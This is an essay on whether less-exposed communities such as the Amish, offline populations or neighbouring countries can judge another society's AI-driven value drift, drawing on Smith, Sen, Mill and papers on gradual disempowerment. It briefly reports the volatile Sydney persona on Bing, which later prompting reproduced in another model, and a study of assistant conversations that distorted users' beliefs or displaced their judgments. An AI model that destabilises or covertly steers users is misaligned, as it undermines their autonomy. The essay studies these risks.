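# Outside cultures and less-exposed communities as judges of another society's value drift

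## Value change that its own society approves, and the appeal to outsiders

Value drift is a gradual change in a society's values that nobody chose as a whole. For instance, most Europeans came to marry for love over several centuries without anyone deciding that they should. The term covers both good and bad changes. It has become a topic in writing on artificial intelligence because AI systems now select, rank, recommend and often write what people read, watch and hear ("AI curation"). A community's exposure is how much AI curation has shaped its culture, directly or through other people.

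People who have been through such a change can only judge it with the values they now hold, which may themselves have changed. A large majority of a society may sincerely approve of twenty years of drift because the drift produced the standards they judge it by. One proposed way around this self-endorsement is to ask outsiders, meaning people or communities that the society did not shape. The most promising would be less-exposed communities, abroad or in the same country, where AI curation has had markedly less influence.

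In an invented case, a heavily exposed society gradually stops prizing long friendships between people who disagree. Its members once admired such friendships and put up with the arguments, but after twenty years they find the friendships a needless strain. Now 85 percent of them approve of the change, though 80 percent would once have objected to it. A less-exposed neighbouring country with a similar language and history still keeps up these friendships, and most people there call the change a loss. They may be right, but they may only be describing their own habits, or the matter may be none of their business.

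### How culture depended on its human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of how AI might loosen the tie between culture and human interests. It describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system ever seizing power. The paper defines culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and treats it in evolutionary terms, with ideas and practices as variants that compete for adopters. Some variants spread because they benefit their adopters, as a recipe or a method of settling quarrels does. Others spread by exploiting a psychological weakness or through coercion. The paper compares these two kinds to mutualists and parasites in biology.

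Cultural variants, whether useful or harmful, needed people to carry them. Kulveit and colleagues infer that useful variants tended to spread because the communities that held them did well. The damage from harmful variants was limited, since a pattern that badly undermined its host community usually disappeared when that community failed in competition with others. They call this a guardrail but admit it was a rough one, since harmful customs that persisted generally did so by offering some benefit in return. People have also steered culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation.

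The guardrail they describe needed more than one community. A ruinous custom died out because communities without it did better. So the argument already depended on differences between societies before anyone proposed asking outsiders to judge.

The printing press and the video camera changed how culture travelled, but people still had to make it, pass it on and take it in. AI could gradually take over each of those roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to let this happen for ordinary reasons. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from one another. Machine-made songs and stories are cheap and tailored to the individual customer. And once much of conversation and entertainment runs through AI, a person who avoids it has less company.

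Cultural evolution would then change in two ways. First, variants that AI systems process and transmit easily would gain an advantage, whether or not they suit people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could afterwards bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model. The researchers consider the actual harm small. Second, AI systems could try out new variants faster than people learn which ones to distrust. Societies have taken decades to grow wary of spam and addictive feeds.

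In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose arts are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states they live in. They say that such an outcome "is not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer what happens. In the severe outcome, an ideology no longer depends on human carriers, so it can ruin people without slowing its own spread. The friendship case belongs at the mild end, since everyone in it is fed and most are content.

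The argument is also weakest in mild cases, for reasons that appear in two of the paper's footnotes. In one, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they set aside whether the system is ethical or just. In the other, they concede that culture shapes what humans want as well as reflecting it. They point out that the modern Western idea of individuality and freedom as a central source of flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They still hold that one "can still meaningfully analyze how different cultural patterns affect human welfare".

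These two notes are hard to reconcile. Under the definition, a culture becomes better aligned when it changes people's wants to match what it supplies, and the society in the example gives 85 people in 100 what they want. To call that a misalignment, one needs a measure of welfare that the culture has not already changed. Such measures exist for some effects. Almost everyone would agree that a culture that shortens lives does harm, and researchers could check whether people with fewer dissenting friends fall ill more often or have nobody to call on when they do. They could not use such measures to determine whether those friendships were worth having for their own sake.

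The wording is inconsistent on the same point. In the abstract of the longer paper, AI weakens society's implicit alignment with "human interests"; the same sentence in the version for a machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), has "human preferences". The two terms are equivalent if people's interests consist in getting what they want, but on other theories of welfare the choice between them determines whether the friendship case is a problem at all.

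### Whether the change conceals itself

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people notice when they cannot find work or their votes stop counting, but may not notice cultural displacement, because it changes the preferences they would use to detect it. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and warns that the drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss that would motivate resistance". Safeguards that depend on people complaining, such as public consultations, boycotts and elections, would then fail. Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies set rules for each new class of cultural AI application before any company deploys it, so that the people judging it have not yet been changed by it. Sahoo acknowledges that an assembly may choose, through a fair process, the very change that the scheme counts as disempowerment, and that the scheme would have to respect that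 choice.

Sahoo argues that the reflexivity problem exists but presents no data on a society that lost something and failed to notice. The paper's formal results concern its proposed rules, and Sahoo describes them as "not empirical claims". The concealment is also partly a matter of definition, because Sahoo counts a process as memetic capture only if people can no longer recognise the displacement. Drift that everybody noticed would not count, however common it might be.

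*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper about skills, introduces a parallel idea called "preference inversion". It applies to a person who prefers to keep delegating a task to AI, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. All three conditions must hold, so someone who delegates while acknowledging the loss does not qualify. An outsider can check for a lost skill by taking away the navigation app and seeing whether the person gets home. There is no equally simple test for a change in values. People in the friendship case might easily sit through a disagreement when tested and still see no point in doing it again.

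The closest evidence concerns individuals rather than societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over value judgments, or replace the user's decisions with the AI's. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for each of these. In a separate set of user feedback, however, exchanges with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline, so people evidently can approve of exchanges that carry these risks. But these were ratings of short exchanges by the people in them, and the researchers acknowledge that users may simply like to defer. Some users also regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me", which shows that the AI's influence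 was not completely hidden from them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. Jedlička objects that in these scenarios feedback only makes matters worse while society looks on, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023.

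This history is stronger evidence against a smooth slide into disempowerment than against concealment. The Luddites were losing their livelihoods, a kind of harm Sahoo already expects people to notice, and their standards for judging it had not changed. Two of Jedlička's other points apply more strongly to the friendship case. First, people within one society react differently to the same technology, and some will resist it. In the friendship case, up to 15 people in 100 do not approve. Second, AI spreads at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. If that continues, for some time there will still be less-exposed communities to ask.

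### Change, drift and loss

Two opinion surveys taken twenty years apart would be enough to show that the society in the example has changed. Showing that it has drifted requires some history, because the drift came from many small choices, such as picking a more agreeable companion or muting an acquaintance, and nobody chose the overall result. The change is a loss only if it is for the worse by some stated standard. The disappearance of the friendships is a loss by the society's old standard and a relief by its new one. If the standard is whether people have somebody at their bedside when they are ill, the answer is unknown until someone counts. Much argument about cultural decline makes no progress because the parties agree on the change but never say which standard they are using.

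The strength of the 85 approvals as evidence of improvement depends on how likely such wide approval would be after a loss. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether the change was an improvement or a loss, and that an improvement would have a 0.9 chance of producing such approval. If Sahoo is entirely right, a loss would have the same chance, because it would bring its own approval with it, and the odds would stay even. If concealment is only partial, and a loss would have a 0.6 chance of producing such approval, the probability of an improvement rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. These figures are made up, but they show that self-endorsement is weaker evidence the more the reflexivity claim is true. Nobody knows to what degree it is true.

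The 80 who would once have objected are no better placed to judge the change, because they would have judged it by the old values. Siding with them would mean relying on the past society's approval of its own values instead of the present society's. People have also objected in advance to many changes that their grandchildren were glad of.

The neighbour might add independence, the degree to which a judge's verdict comes from something other than the cause of the change being judged. AI curation did not shape the neighbour's view of friendship, or shaped it less. But the neighbour's own customs did shape it, and a relativist, who holds that moral judgments are valid only relative to a culture's or a person's standards, will say that the neighbour has merely reported those customs.

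### What gives an outsider standing

Standing is whatever entitles someone's judgment to be heard. Philosophers have discussed it mostly in connection with blame, and they use the word in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame recommends falling back on a minimal sense, which is simply eligibility. Three grounds of eligibility matter for outsiders who judge value drift: knowledge, clean hands and a right to a say. A person can have any of them without the others.

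The plainest requirement for an outside judge is knowledge of the society being judged. In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure (2025) imagines someone calling from a porch that one of the married neighbours is at fault over the rubbish, without knowing how the couple divide the chores. People in a neighbouring country may be just as uninformed. If a society has lost the old friendships in which people met disagreement, but they now meet it at work or in clubs that visitors never see, the outsiders' verdict of loss rests on a factual mistake.

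The idea of clean hands owes much to G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which starts from a 2003 radio interview in which Israel's ambassador in London said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asks who may say such a thing to whom. A criticism can be sound even if the critic is badly placed to make it, either because the critic has done the same thing or because the critic helped bring about the act by ordering it, forcing it, supplying the means or leaving no reasonable alternative. The person criticised can then answer "who are you to talk?" without denying the charge. In the friendship case, the neighbour could be answered this way if it had let its own cross-party friendships lapse, or if its companies had built the recommendation systems and sold them across the border.

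Philosophers dispute how widely that retort applies. On R. Jay Wallace's account, as summarised in the encyclopedia entry, hypocrites offend against the equal standing of persons by giving their own interest in escaping blame more weight than other people's. Other philosophers doubt that it is wise to dismiss hypocrites at all. The retort can also be used against whoever makes it, as happened to Cohen. A later article with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen's condemnation of Israel's condemnation was ungrounded and came from anger, and that Cohen therefore had no standing to voice it.

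Yaure's own view is that a critic's standing matters only as a proxy for whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. People ask whether a critic is a hypocrite or a meddler because such critics tend to get the facts or the severity wrong. To test this, Yaure imagines a student of politics who knows a foreign party thoroughly, has no stake in it, and publicly blames its leader for treating a member unfairly. If the blame is accurate and proportionate, Yaure finds nothing plainly inappropriate in it. On this view, "who are you to talk?" is an indirect way of asking how the critic knows, or how much the critic is demanding.

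That seems right for the friendship case, and there is a further reason to give clean hands a modest role. The whole discussion concerns blame, which on Yaure's definition is accurate only if it picks out a wrongful act and the people responsible for it. Drift, by definition, is a change that nobody chose as a whole. Neighbours can say that something valuable has gone without accusing anyone, and this can be true even if their own hands are dirty. Dirty hands are still a reason to look twice at their motive, since it is pleasant to believe that a neighbouring society is in decline.

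Outsiders may be able to judge a society's values without having a right to a say in them. The classic text on that right is the end of John Stuart Mill's *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual* (1859), the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. Mobs had driven the Mormons out of their earlier homes, and they had settled in a remote desert, where they practised polygamy. A writer of the day proposed a "civilizade" to end it. Mill detested polygamy, called it a riveting of chains on half the community, and agreed that it looked like a step backwards in civilisation. He still denied that any community "has a right to force another to be civilised", provided that the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations, they let the discontented leave, and the sufferers had not asked outsiders for help. Within those limits, outsiders could send missionaries to preach against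 polygamy and use fair means to oppose the spread of such doctrines at home.

Mill also saw the problem of self-endorsement, at least in passing. He observed that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs. He attributed this to custom, which taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so that many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. Mill still counted their consent as a reason against intervention, even though custom had shaped it.

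Sahoo's argument makes Mill's last condition, that the sufferers call for help, harder to defend. If drift hides the loss from those who bear it, they will never call, and the condition will give the most protection from interference to the societies where outside help would matter most. But without the condition, any meddler could justify interfering by claiming that the people of another society are too far gone to know their own misery, as would-be civilisers have often claimed. It seems better to keep the condition and rely on Mill's allowance for missionaries, which already lets outsiders speak.

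Outsiders' judgments can be worth hearing even when the outsiders have no authority. A passer-by who smells gas has no rights over the house, but the owner would be foolish to ignore the warning for that reason. Similarly, the charge made by Yaure's student of politics may be accurate, but if the student demanded that the party leader answer to foreign critics, the leader could properly refuse. The neighbour's verdict on the lost friendships can also give the society a reason to look again, though the decision remains the society's. The strength of that reason depends on what the neighbour knows and how independent the verdict is, not on whether the neighbour has a right to a say.

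### Judge, witness and point of comparison

Proposals to consult outsiders often treat several roles as one, though the roles have different requirements. An outsider acting as judge decides whether a change was a loss. The judge needs an explicit standard, fairly good knowledge of both ways of life, and independence. If the verdict is to bind anyone, the judge also needs a right to a say in the matter, which on Mill's view a foreign community almost never has.

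Outsiders have less to prove as witnesses than as judges, because a witness need not claim that anyone else's life has got worse. People in the neighbouring country can describe what it is like to have argued with the same friend for thirty years, including what they get from it and the dinners it has spoiled. Listeners can still decide that the arguments were not worth the spoiled dinners. The witnesses know this way of life by acquaintance, which comes from having lived it. Younger members of the exposed society may lack that knowledge, and if so, their approval rests on a comparison they cannot make.

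Researchers can use an outside community as a comparison group, measuring its attitudes without asking for its judgement, as they have measured places that television reached late. In the exposed society, the share of people who objected to giving up these friendships fell from 80% to at most 15%, a fall of at least 65 points. Suppose that among the neighbours it fell from 80% to 70% over the same twenty years. Those 10 points presumably reflect changes common to both countries, such as ageing or the growth of cities. Subtracting them leaves at least 55 points for differences between the two countries, including AI curation. The comparison is evidence about what caused the change but does not show whether it was a loss. It also assumes that the two societies would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and that the neighbours' exposure really was low. If they were getting the same feeds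 second-hand, through cousins across the border, then AI curation also caused part of their 10-point fall, and the subtraction understates its effect.

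## Who is less exposed to AI-curated culture

People can take in AI-curated culture without opening an app. Strictly, a person's exposure is the difference between their current culture and the one they would have had without AI curation. Nobody can observe that second culture, so researchers measure contact with AI instead, which is only a rough guide. One person may use a chatbot every day for spreadsheets and keep the values they grew up with, while another may change their mind about marriage after a month of watching short videos.

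People can encounter AI-curated culture directly, by scrolling through a ranked feed or confiding in a chatbot, or indirectly, through the people around them. In the friendship case, a man who owns no phone can still lose his oldest friends because years of agreeable feeds and AI companions have left them with no patience for arguing with him. More distant influence comes through goods, schools, news and migrants. A shopkeeper stocks whatever sold best on an online marketplace, a teacher drafts lessons with a chatbot, a radio presenter reads out a story that did well on social media, and a daughter who works in the city comes home with new ideas about whom to marry. Adoption statistics cover only some of the direct contact.

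### Offline people and AI users

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet and 2 billion do not. Internet use is much lower in low-income countries (32%) than in high-income ones (93%), and worldwide it is lower in rural areas (63%) than in urban ones (82%).

Few of the 2 billion live beyond the reach of a network, though. The ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G signal. The other 3% can account for at most one in eight of the 24% who do not go online, so at least seven in eight offline people live where a neighbour or grandchild could be watching videos on a phone. Many of them cannot afford to go online themselves. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the level the ITU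 considers affordable. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

Figures on AI use are newer and rougher. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates the share of users from usage data on its own products, adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), citing Microsoft's next edition, reported that the share reached 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. That quarter, the share was 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). Cambodia had the lowest share in the first-quarter table, at 5.7%.

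The gap in AI use between the North and the poorer South has grown from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6. Use is rising in both, and has gone up by nearly a quarter in the South in about a year. People in the North are now about 1.78 times as likely to use AI as people in the South, little changed from about 1.75 times in early 2025.

These percentages measure exposure to AI curation poorly. One question to a chatbot counts the same as a nightly conversation with an AI companion. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's figures, warns that they leave out AI features inside other software. They also leave out the recommendation systems behind video and news feeds, which for many people are the main form of AI curation. China's figure is 16.4%, level with Peru and Guatemala, though hundreds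 of millions of Chinese people watch videos chosen by recommendation systems.

Data are also scarcest where exposure is probably lowest. When Microsoft has too little information about a country, it uses the regional average. Twelve West African countries, including Niger and Nigeria, therefore have the same share in its table, 10.1%, and Eritrea has the same 7.6% as Uganda. A researcher who used that table to choose Niger as a less-exposed community would be relying on a regional average.

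Even in the countries at the bottom of the table, many people probably know someone who uses AI. If 5.7% of people use AI, as in Cambodia, and someone has twenty regular contacts drawn at random, the chance that none of them uses AI is 0.943 to the power of 20, or about 31%. More than two in three people would therefore know at least one user. Real contacts are not random, and a rice farmer whose friends are all rice farmers is more likely to know none. Even so, AI may affect some of the 94% who don't use it, through people they know.

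Migration links the countries at the two ends of the table. The Emirates employ large numbers of workers from Bangladesh, where Microsoft's estimate of AI use is 7.8%. Those workers may well use AI less than office staff in Dubai, but they live among people who use it and call people back home.

### What else differs

The neighbouring country in the friendship case is a convenient comparison because it resembles the exposed society in language and history. Real less-exposed communities usually differ from exposed ones in many other ways, and any of those differences could explain why they value different things. Someone other than an AI company also chooses much of what their members read and hear.

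The largest less-exposed group is people kept from AI by poverty and missing infrastructure. Microsoft attributes low AI use in the Global South to gaps in electricity, internet access and digital skills. Only 48% of people there have basic digital skills, compared with 70% in the Global North. People who lack these things also tend to have less money and schooling, and to depend more on their relatives. People in a village where every family needs its neighbours' help at harvest will value loyalty for reasons unrelated to AI. Elders, preachers and local radio select much of the culture they encounter. The villagers' low exposure does not show what they think of AI, since they have never had the chance to turn it down, and many would presumably use it if they could.

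In some countries, the government decides what people read. North Korea is one of them, so AI recommendation systems probably shape very little of what its citizens read, though the country does not appear in Microsoft's table. A North Korean panel judging the decline of friendship in Seoul would be highly independent of AI curation, but its verdict would be almost worthless because the panel would not be independent of its government.

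Some religious communities limit their exposure by rule. Many Haredi Jews, the most strictly Orthodox, carry rabbi-approved "kosher" phones that cannot open the web, or put filters on ordinary phones. Unlike the villagers, they have considered at least part of what the exposed society uses and declined it. But they also run their own schools, marry young and have large families, and many of the men spend years in full-time religious study. Rabbis and teachers have great influence over what they read. If they turn out to have closer friendships than their secular neighbours, the phone restrictions are only one of several likely reasons.

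The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who drive visitors away, may be the least exposed community on Earth, but they cannot serve as judges. No outsider can hold a conversation with them, Indian law forbids approaching the island, and a visitor could bring diseases to which they have no immunity. They also know nothing of the society they would be judging. Other isolated peoples, such as those in the Amazon, pose much the same difficulty, because consulting them would end the isolation for which they were chosen.

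Older people in an exposed society are far easier to reach. They share its language and laws, and when they were young, newspaper editors, broadcasters and clergy selected most of the culture they encountered. They are not strictly outsiders, but their society formed them before AI curation began, and some of them have lived both before and after the change. However, they differ from the young in age as well as exposure. A woman of seventy-five who says that friendships used to go deeper may be right about the society, or she may think so because she has lost most of her friends. Her exposure is also probably not very low if she has a smartphone and her children get their news from a feed.

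### How the Amish review a technology

The Amish come closer than most groups to being usable outside judges. They live in a heavily exposed country, speak both English and their own German dialect, and do business with their non-Amish neighbours every day. They also have long experience judging how a technology would affect a community.

The Amish limit their ties to the wider world for religious reasons. Donald Kraybill, a scholar who studies them, told Michigan Public in 2013 that they see life on earth as part of a journey to heaven, and that a pilgrim who becomes too embedded in this world may never complete it. They can still accept some new devices. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, describes church elders discussing whether a technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and then trying experiments and compromises.

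The Amish can also wait and see what a technology does to everyone else. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, reported one Amish reply in an interview with Quartz: "Look what they did to your society." This is an outsider's judgment that a society has lost something, made for the Amish's own purposes and by a fairly clear standard, which is what happens to families, communities and faith. In effect, the Amish treat the rest of America as the treatment group and themselves as the control group, which works only if others adopt the technology first.

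Many Amish churches have accepted solar panels and e-bikes, and their compromises can be quite precise. This selectivity weakens the objection that the Amish would have reached the same judgement anyway because their faith leads them to expect harm from worldly things. The objection would be very strong if the churches refused everything, since their disapproval would then reveal nothing about the thing they were judging.

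In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a compromise over mobile phones, drawing on three years of fieldwork that began in 2012. In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left home every day and needed a way to telephone. Several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones, fearing that private text messages would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would lead them to pornography. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call. The ministers had evidently worked out which features of a mobile phone worried them, and the crews kept the other features.

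However, a church's rules do not show how exposed its members are. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them. One contact, a 57-year-old minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account and maintained that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems, who interviewed about 30 Amish thought leaders, interprets such cases as families having room to adapt within ongoing conversations in the church, rather than as hypocrisy. Even if that is right, researchers who want to know a community's exposure still have to ask its members which devices they carry.

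### Amish use of AI in Holmes County

In the spring of 2026, the journalist Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county, and published *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) in New York magazine. He spent time with the Wengerds, a large family of early adopters. Daniel Wengerd, a minister in an Old Order church, has helped make its decisions about technology. The church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and religiously filtered internet access. About 2,600 Amish churches across the country make such decisions separately, so neighboring churches may have different rules.

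The family mostly uses AI for work. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, citing German's article, reports that Amish men in the county use it to write emails, draft contracts and build spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, said of doing business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Lewis, one of the younger Wengerds, had to research an excavating machine for a concrete contractor with no computer to hand. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that he took out a flip phone and dialled a number at which ChatGPT answers aloud. The church had not anticipated this when it banned smartphones. A reader who identified as Amish commented on the post that the number was "unheard of for me".

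That reader is probably more typical than the Wengerds. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, told German that fewer than half of the county's Amish have access to the internet and that under 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000 people, that is at most about 2,000 people, or 5%. The article's title suggests more enthusiasm for AI than these figures support.

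Yoder's figures are one well-placed person's estimates, not survey results. Amish America wonders whether they account for young people, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their parents can. Yoder's figures also count everyone who has ever tried AI, while Microsoft counts people of working age who used it in a given period. Amish families are large, so perhaps half of the 40,000 people are children. If none of those children has tried AI, then at most 10% of the adults have, which is still less than a third of the American rate of 33.0%. By this measure, the Amish of Holmes County have about as little exposure to AI as the least exposed countries in Microsoft's table, although they live an hour or two's drive from Cleveland.

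Their exposure also varies from one part of life to another, which a single percentage doesn't show. According to Harrison Dupré, none of the people German interviewed used a smartphone, and their internet access was filtered and almost entirely confined to the workplace. John Wengerd, who is 19 and sells chickens, said "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff" and goes home to ride a horse instead. So AI may influence how these men write to customers but have almost no influence on how they spend an evening with friends. A community could therefore be quite a good judge of what AI has done to friendship, even if it is a poor judge of how AI has changed business manners.

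AI use doesn't always stay at work, though. Daniel Wengerd used a chatbot to help write a Valentine to his wife, Mary Ellen, who noticed at once: "This is so not my husband." She had not used AI herself, but she was exposed to it through her husband, even in something as private as a Valentine. She noticed because she knows how Daniel writes, an advantage people don't have when they receive machine-written letters from strangers.

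Running businesses is likely to expose the Amish to more AI. Michigan Public reported in 2013 that they were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them were running businesses instead of farms. A church that reviews AI today has to weigh its effect on the community against members' livelihoods, and Ian Wengerd's remark suggests how heavily livelihoods can count. Permission to use AI at work is therefore weak evidence that members think it harmless. A refusal that costs them money would be better evidence of a sincere objection.

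Religion and schooling also separate the Amish from the Americans they might judge. Ems notes that Amish children receive relatively little formal education, that the communities strictly enforce gender roles, and that being shunned after expulsion from a church can be devastating. Bishops, ministers and deacons partly take the place of the recommendation system. They start and steer conversations about technology, and Ems found that these conversations could sway opinion in a close-knit church either way. A church that shuns those it expels will contain few friendships between people who disagree about God, though an Amish farmer may well have known the same neighbours for fifty years and quarrelled with them about fences. Friendships between people who disagree about religion are a good part of what the exposed society in the example has lost.

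Comparing Amish churches with each other would avoid some of these problems. The churches have much the same faith, dialect and schooling, but each makes its own rules, and some allow filtered internet while others allow none. If long friendships were declining in the churches that allow internet but not in the others, AI curation would be a more plausible cause than in a comparison between the Amish and residents of Cleveland. But churches that choose to allow internet may also differ in other ways that affect friendship. Amish America finds AI use mainly in larger, more progressive communities with businesses to run, and people who run businesses may have less time for their friends whether or not they use AI.

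## The argument that distance makes better judges

Low exposure does not by itself make anyone a good judge, as the imaginary North Korean panel shows. The case for consulting outsiders needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Long habit can lead people to approve of things that they would otherwise recognise as bad.
2. The members of a drifting society share their habits, so they would probably approve of the drift whether or not it was a loss.
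3. Some outsiders have not formed those habits.
4. Some of these outsiders know enough about the change that they are more likely to call it a loss if it is one than if it is not.

If all four premises hold, the outsiders' verdict gives the society evidence it could not get from polling its own members. This is true even if the outsiders are no wiser than the members and are sometimes wrong.

### Smith on custom and infanticide

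Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) gives the classic account of how habit corrupts moral judgment. Smith argues that people judge someone else's conduct by imagining themselves in that person's situation and noticing whether they would feel the same way. They are too partial to judge their own conduct fairly this way, so they do better to imagine how an "impartial spectator", someone with no stake in the matter, would see it. Smith also considers how far custom can distort these judgments.

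Smith's worst case is infanticide. Almost all the ancient Greek states, including Athens, allowed parents to abandon newborn babies to hunger or wild animals. Smith supposes the practice began when people were often too poor to feed both themselves and a child, and he largely excuses it in those conditions. Later Greeks did it for convenience, and by then they were so used to it that they no longer saw anything terrible in it. Even their philosophers defended it as useful to the public. Smith names Plato, whom he calls humane, and Aristotle. He thought his own contemporaries reasoned no better when they excused an injustice by saying that it "is commonly done".

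If infanticide for convenience is wrong, as nearly everyone now believes, then neither intelligence nor goodwill protects people from the effect of custom. But Smith thought there were limits to what custom could make people approve of. No custom, he wrote, would reconcile anyone to the conduct of Nero. He also thought that custom distorted judgments about particular practices much more than it harmed a nation's general character, where it mostly leads people to expect a little more of one virtue and a little less of another. In his day, the Poles prized hospitality enough to neglect thrift a little, the Dutch prized thrift enough to be a little less generous, and each nation took its own usual degree of a quality to be the proper middle.

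The lost friendships are more like Polish hospitality than the abandoned babies, because the exposed society has come to want more ease and less loyalty, and there is no obvious victim. By Smith's reasoning, the neighbours will take their own tolerance for argument as the golden mean and call anything less a loss. They would say this even if the other society was no worse off, so their verdict is less informative than a foreigner's horror at infanticide.

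Smith was himself a distant judge, and not always a good one. He had never been to North America, but he repeated reports that parents there arranged every marriage without exception, and he held that "barbarians" in general were habitual liars. He was independent of Native American customs, in that they had not shaped his opinions, but he knew very little about them. He did better when he noted that Europeans were astonished at North American peoples who pressed their children's heads between boards. He pointed out that European women had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, and that custom had made the result agreeable. A Native American visitor would presumably have noticed the corsets at once.

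### Sen on position

*Objectivity and Position* (1992), by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, explains how a whole society can agree on a misleading view without anybody being dishonest or careless. The moon looks small from the Earth, and anyone standing in the same place can confirm this, but how it looks is a poor guide to its actual size. Sen calls such an observation positionally objective, meaning that other people would observe the same thing from the same position. A position can include a person's education and social circumstances as well as their location.

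Sen's best evidence concerns health in India. When he was writing, people in the state of Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, compared with an Indian average of 57, yet Kerala also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported little illness and died much younger. Americans reported more of most illnesses than Keralans did. Sen's explanation is that people with more schooling and better access to doctors are healthier and also quicker to recognise when they are ill. In a 1944 survey of Bengal, after the famine, widowers complained a great deal of indifferent health while widows hardly mentioned it. Sen thinks the widows were no healthier, but that Indian women had come to accept more discomfort and illness as a normal part of life.

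This shows that people can be content with a bad situation because it has lowered their expectations. If approval of value drift works the same way, the 85 percent who approve in the friendship case may agree only because they share a position. But Sen could correct the health surveys by counting deaths, which did not depend on anybody's expectations, and there is no similar count for the worth of a friendship. Kerala is also an awkward example for the claim that distance improves judgment, since Keralans saw their own illnesses more clearly because they had more schooling and more doctors.

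Sen also argues that people can criticise their society from within. In a society that reserves skilled work for men, many people will believe that women are worse at it. A detailed enough description of a believer's upbringing and conformism would fit only people who share the belief. But merely living in that society does not force the belief on anyone, and some who live there will reject it. Similarly, twenty years of agreeable feeds do not compel anyone to find an argumentative friend tiresome, and up to 15 percent of the exposed society still do not approve of the change. A different view can therefore come from inside the society, though consulting outsiders may be the easiest way to hear one from people whom the feeds did not shape.

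Sen recommends comparing observations from several positions and constructing what he calls a trans-positional view. One observation may deserve priority because it explains the others. For example, the moon's real size and distance explain why it looked small from Kansas and large to Neil Armstrong. Sen warns that a satisfactory combined view may not exist, and that nobody is entitled to pick one position and treat it as the truth. This applies to outsiders too, since observers in the neighbouring country also see from a particular position.

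### Open and closed impartiality

Sen (2009) later applied these ideas to justice in *Closed and Open Impartiality*, a chapter of *The Idea of Justice* that distinguishes two ways for a group to judge its own arrangements fairly. Under closed impartiality, only members' views count, while under open impartiality the group also consults outsiders, who may notice what members overlook, but does not give them a vote. In the terms of the earlier discussion of standing, Sen values outsiders for their knowledge and need not give them a right to a say.

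Sen's main example of closed impartiality is the "original position" of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked readers to imagine people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, gifted or not, so that nobody could rig the principles in their own favour. However, everyone in the original position belongs to the same society. Sen objects that the procedure removes each person's bias towards their own interests but not the prejudices they all share, a fault he calls procedural parochialism. Self-endorsement has nearly the same problem. If everyone in the friendship case forgot their own age, income and number of friends, they could still all agree that arguing with friends is pointless.

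Closed impartiality also neglects outsiders whom the group's decisions affect, and Sen thinks it becomes incoherent when a decision changes who belongs to the group, as population policy does. Value drift raises a related difficulty even when the group's membership stays the same, because it changes the values of the people the group consults.

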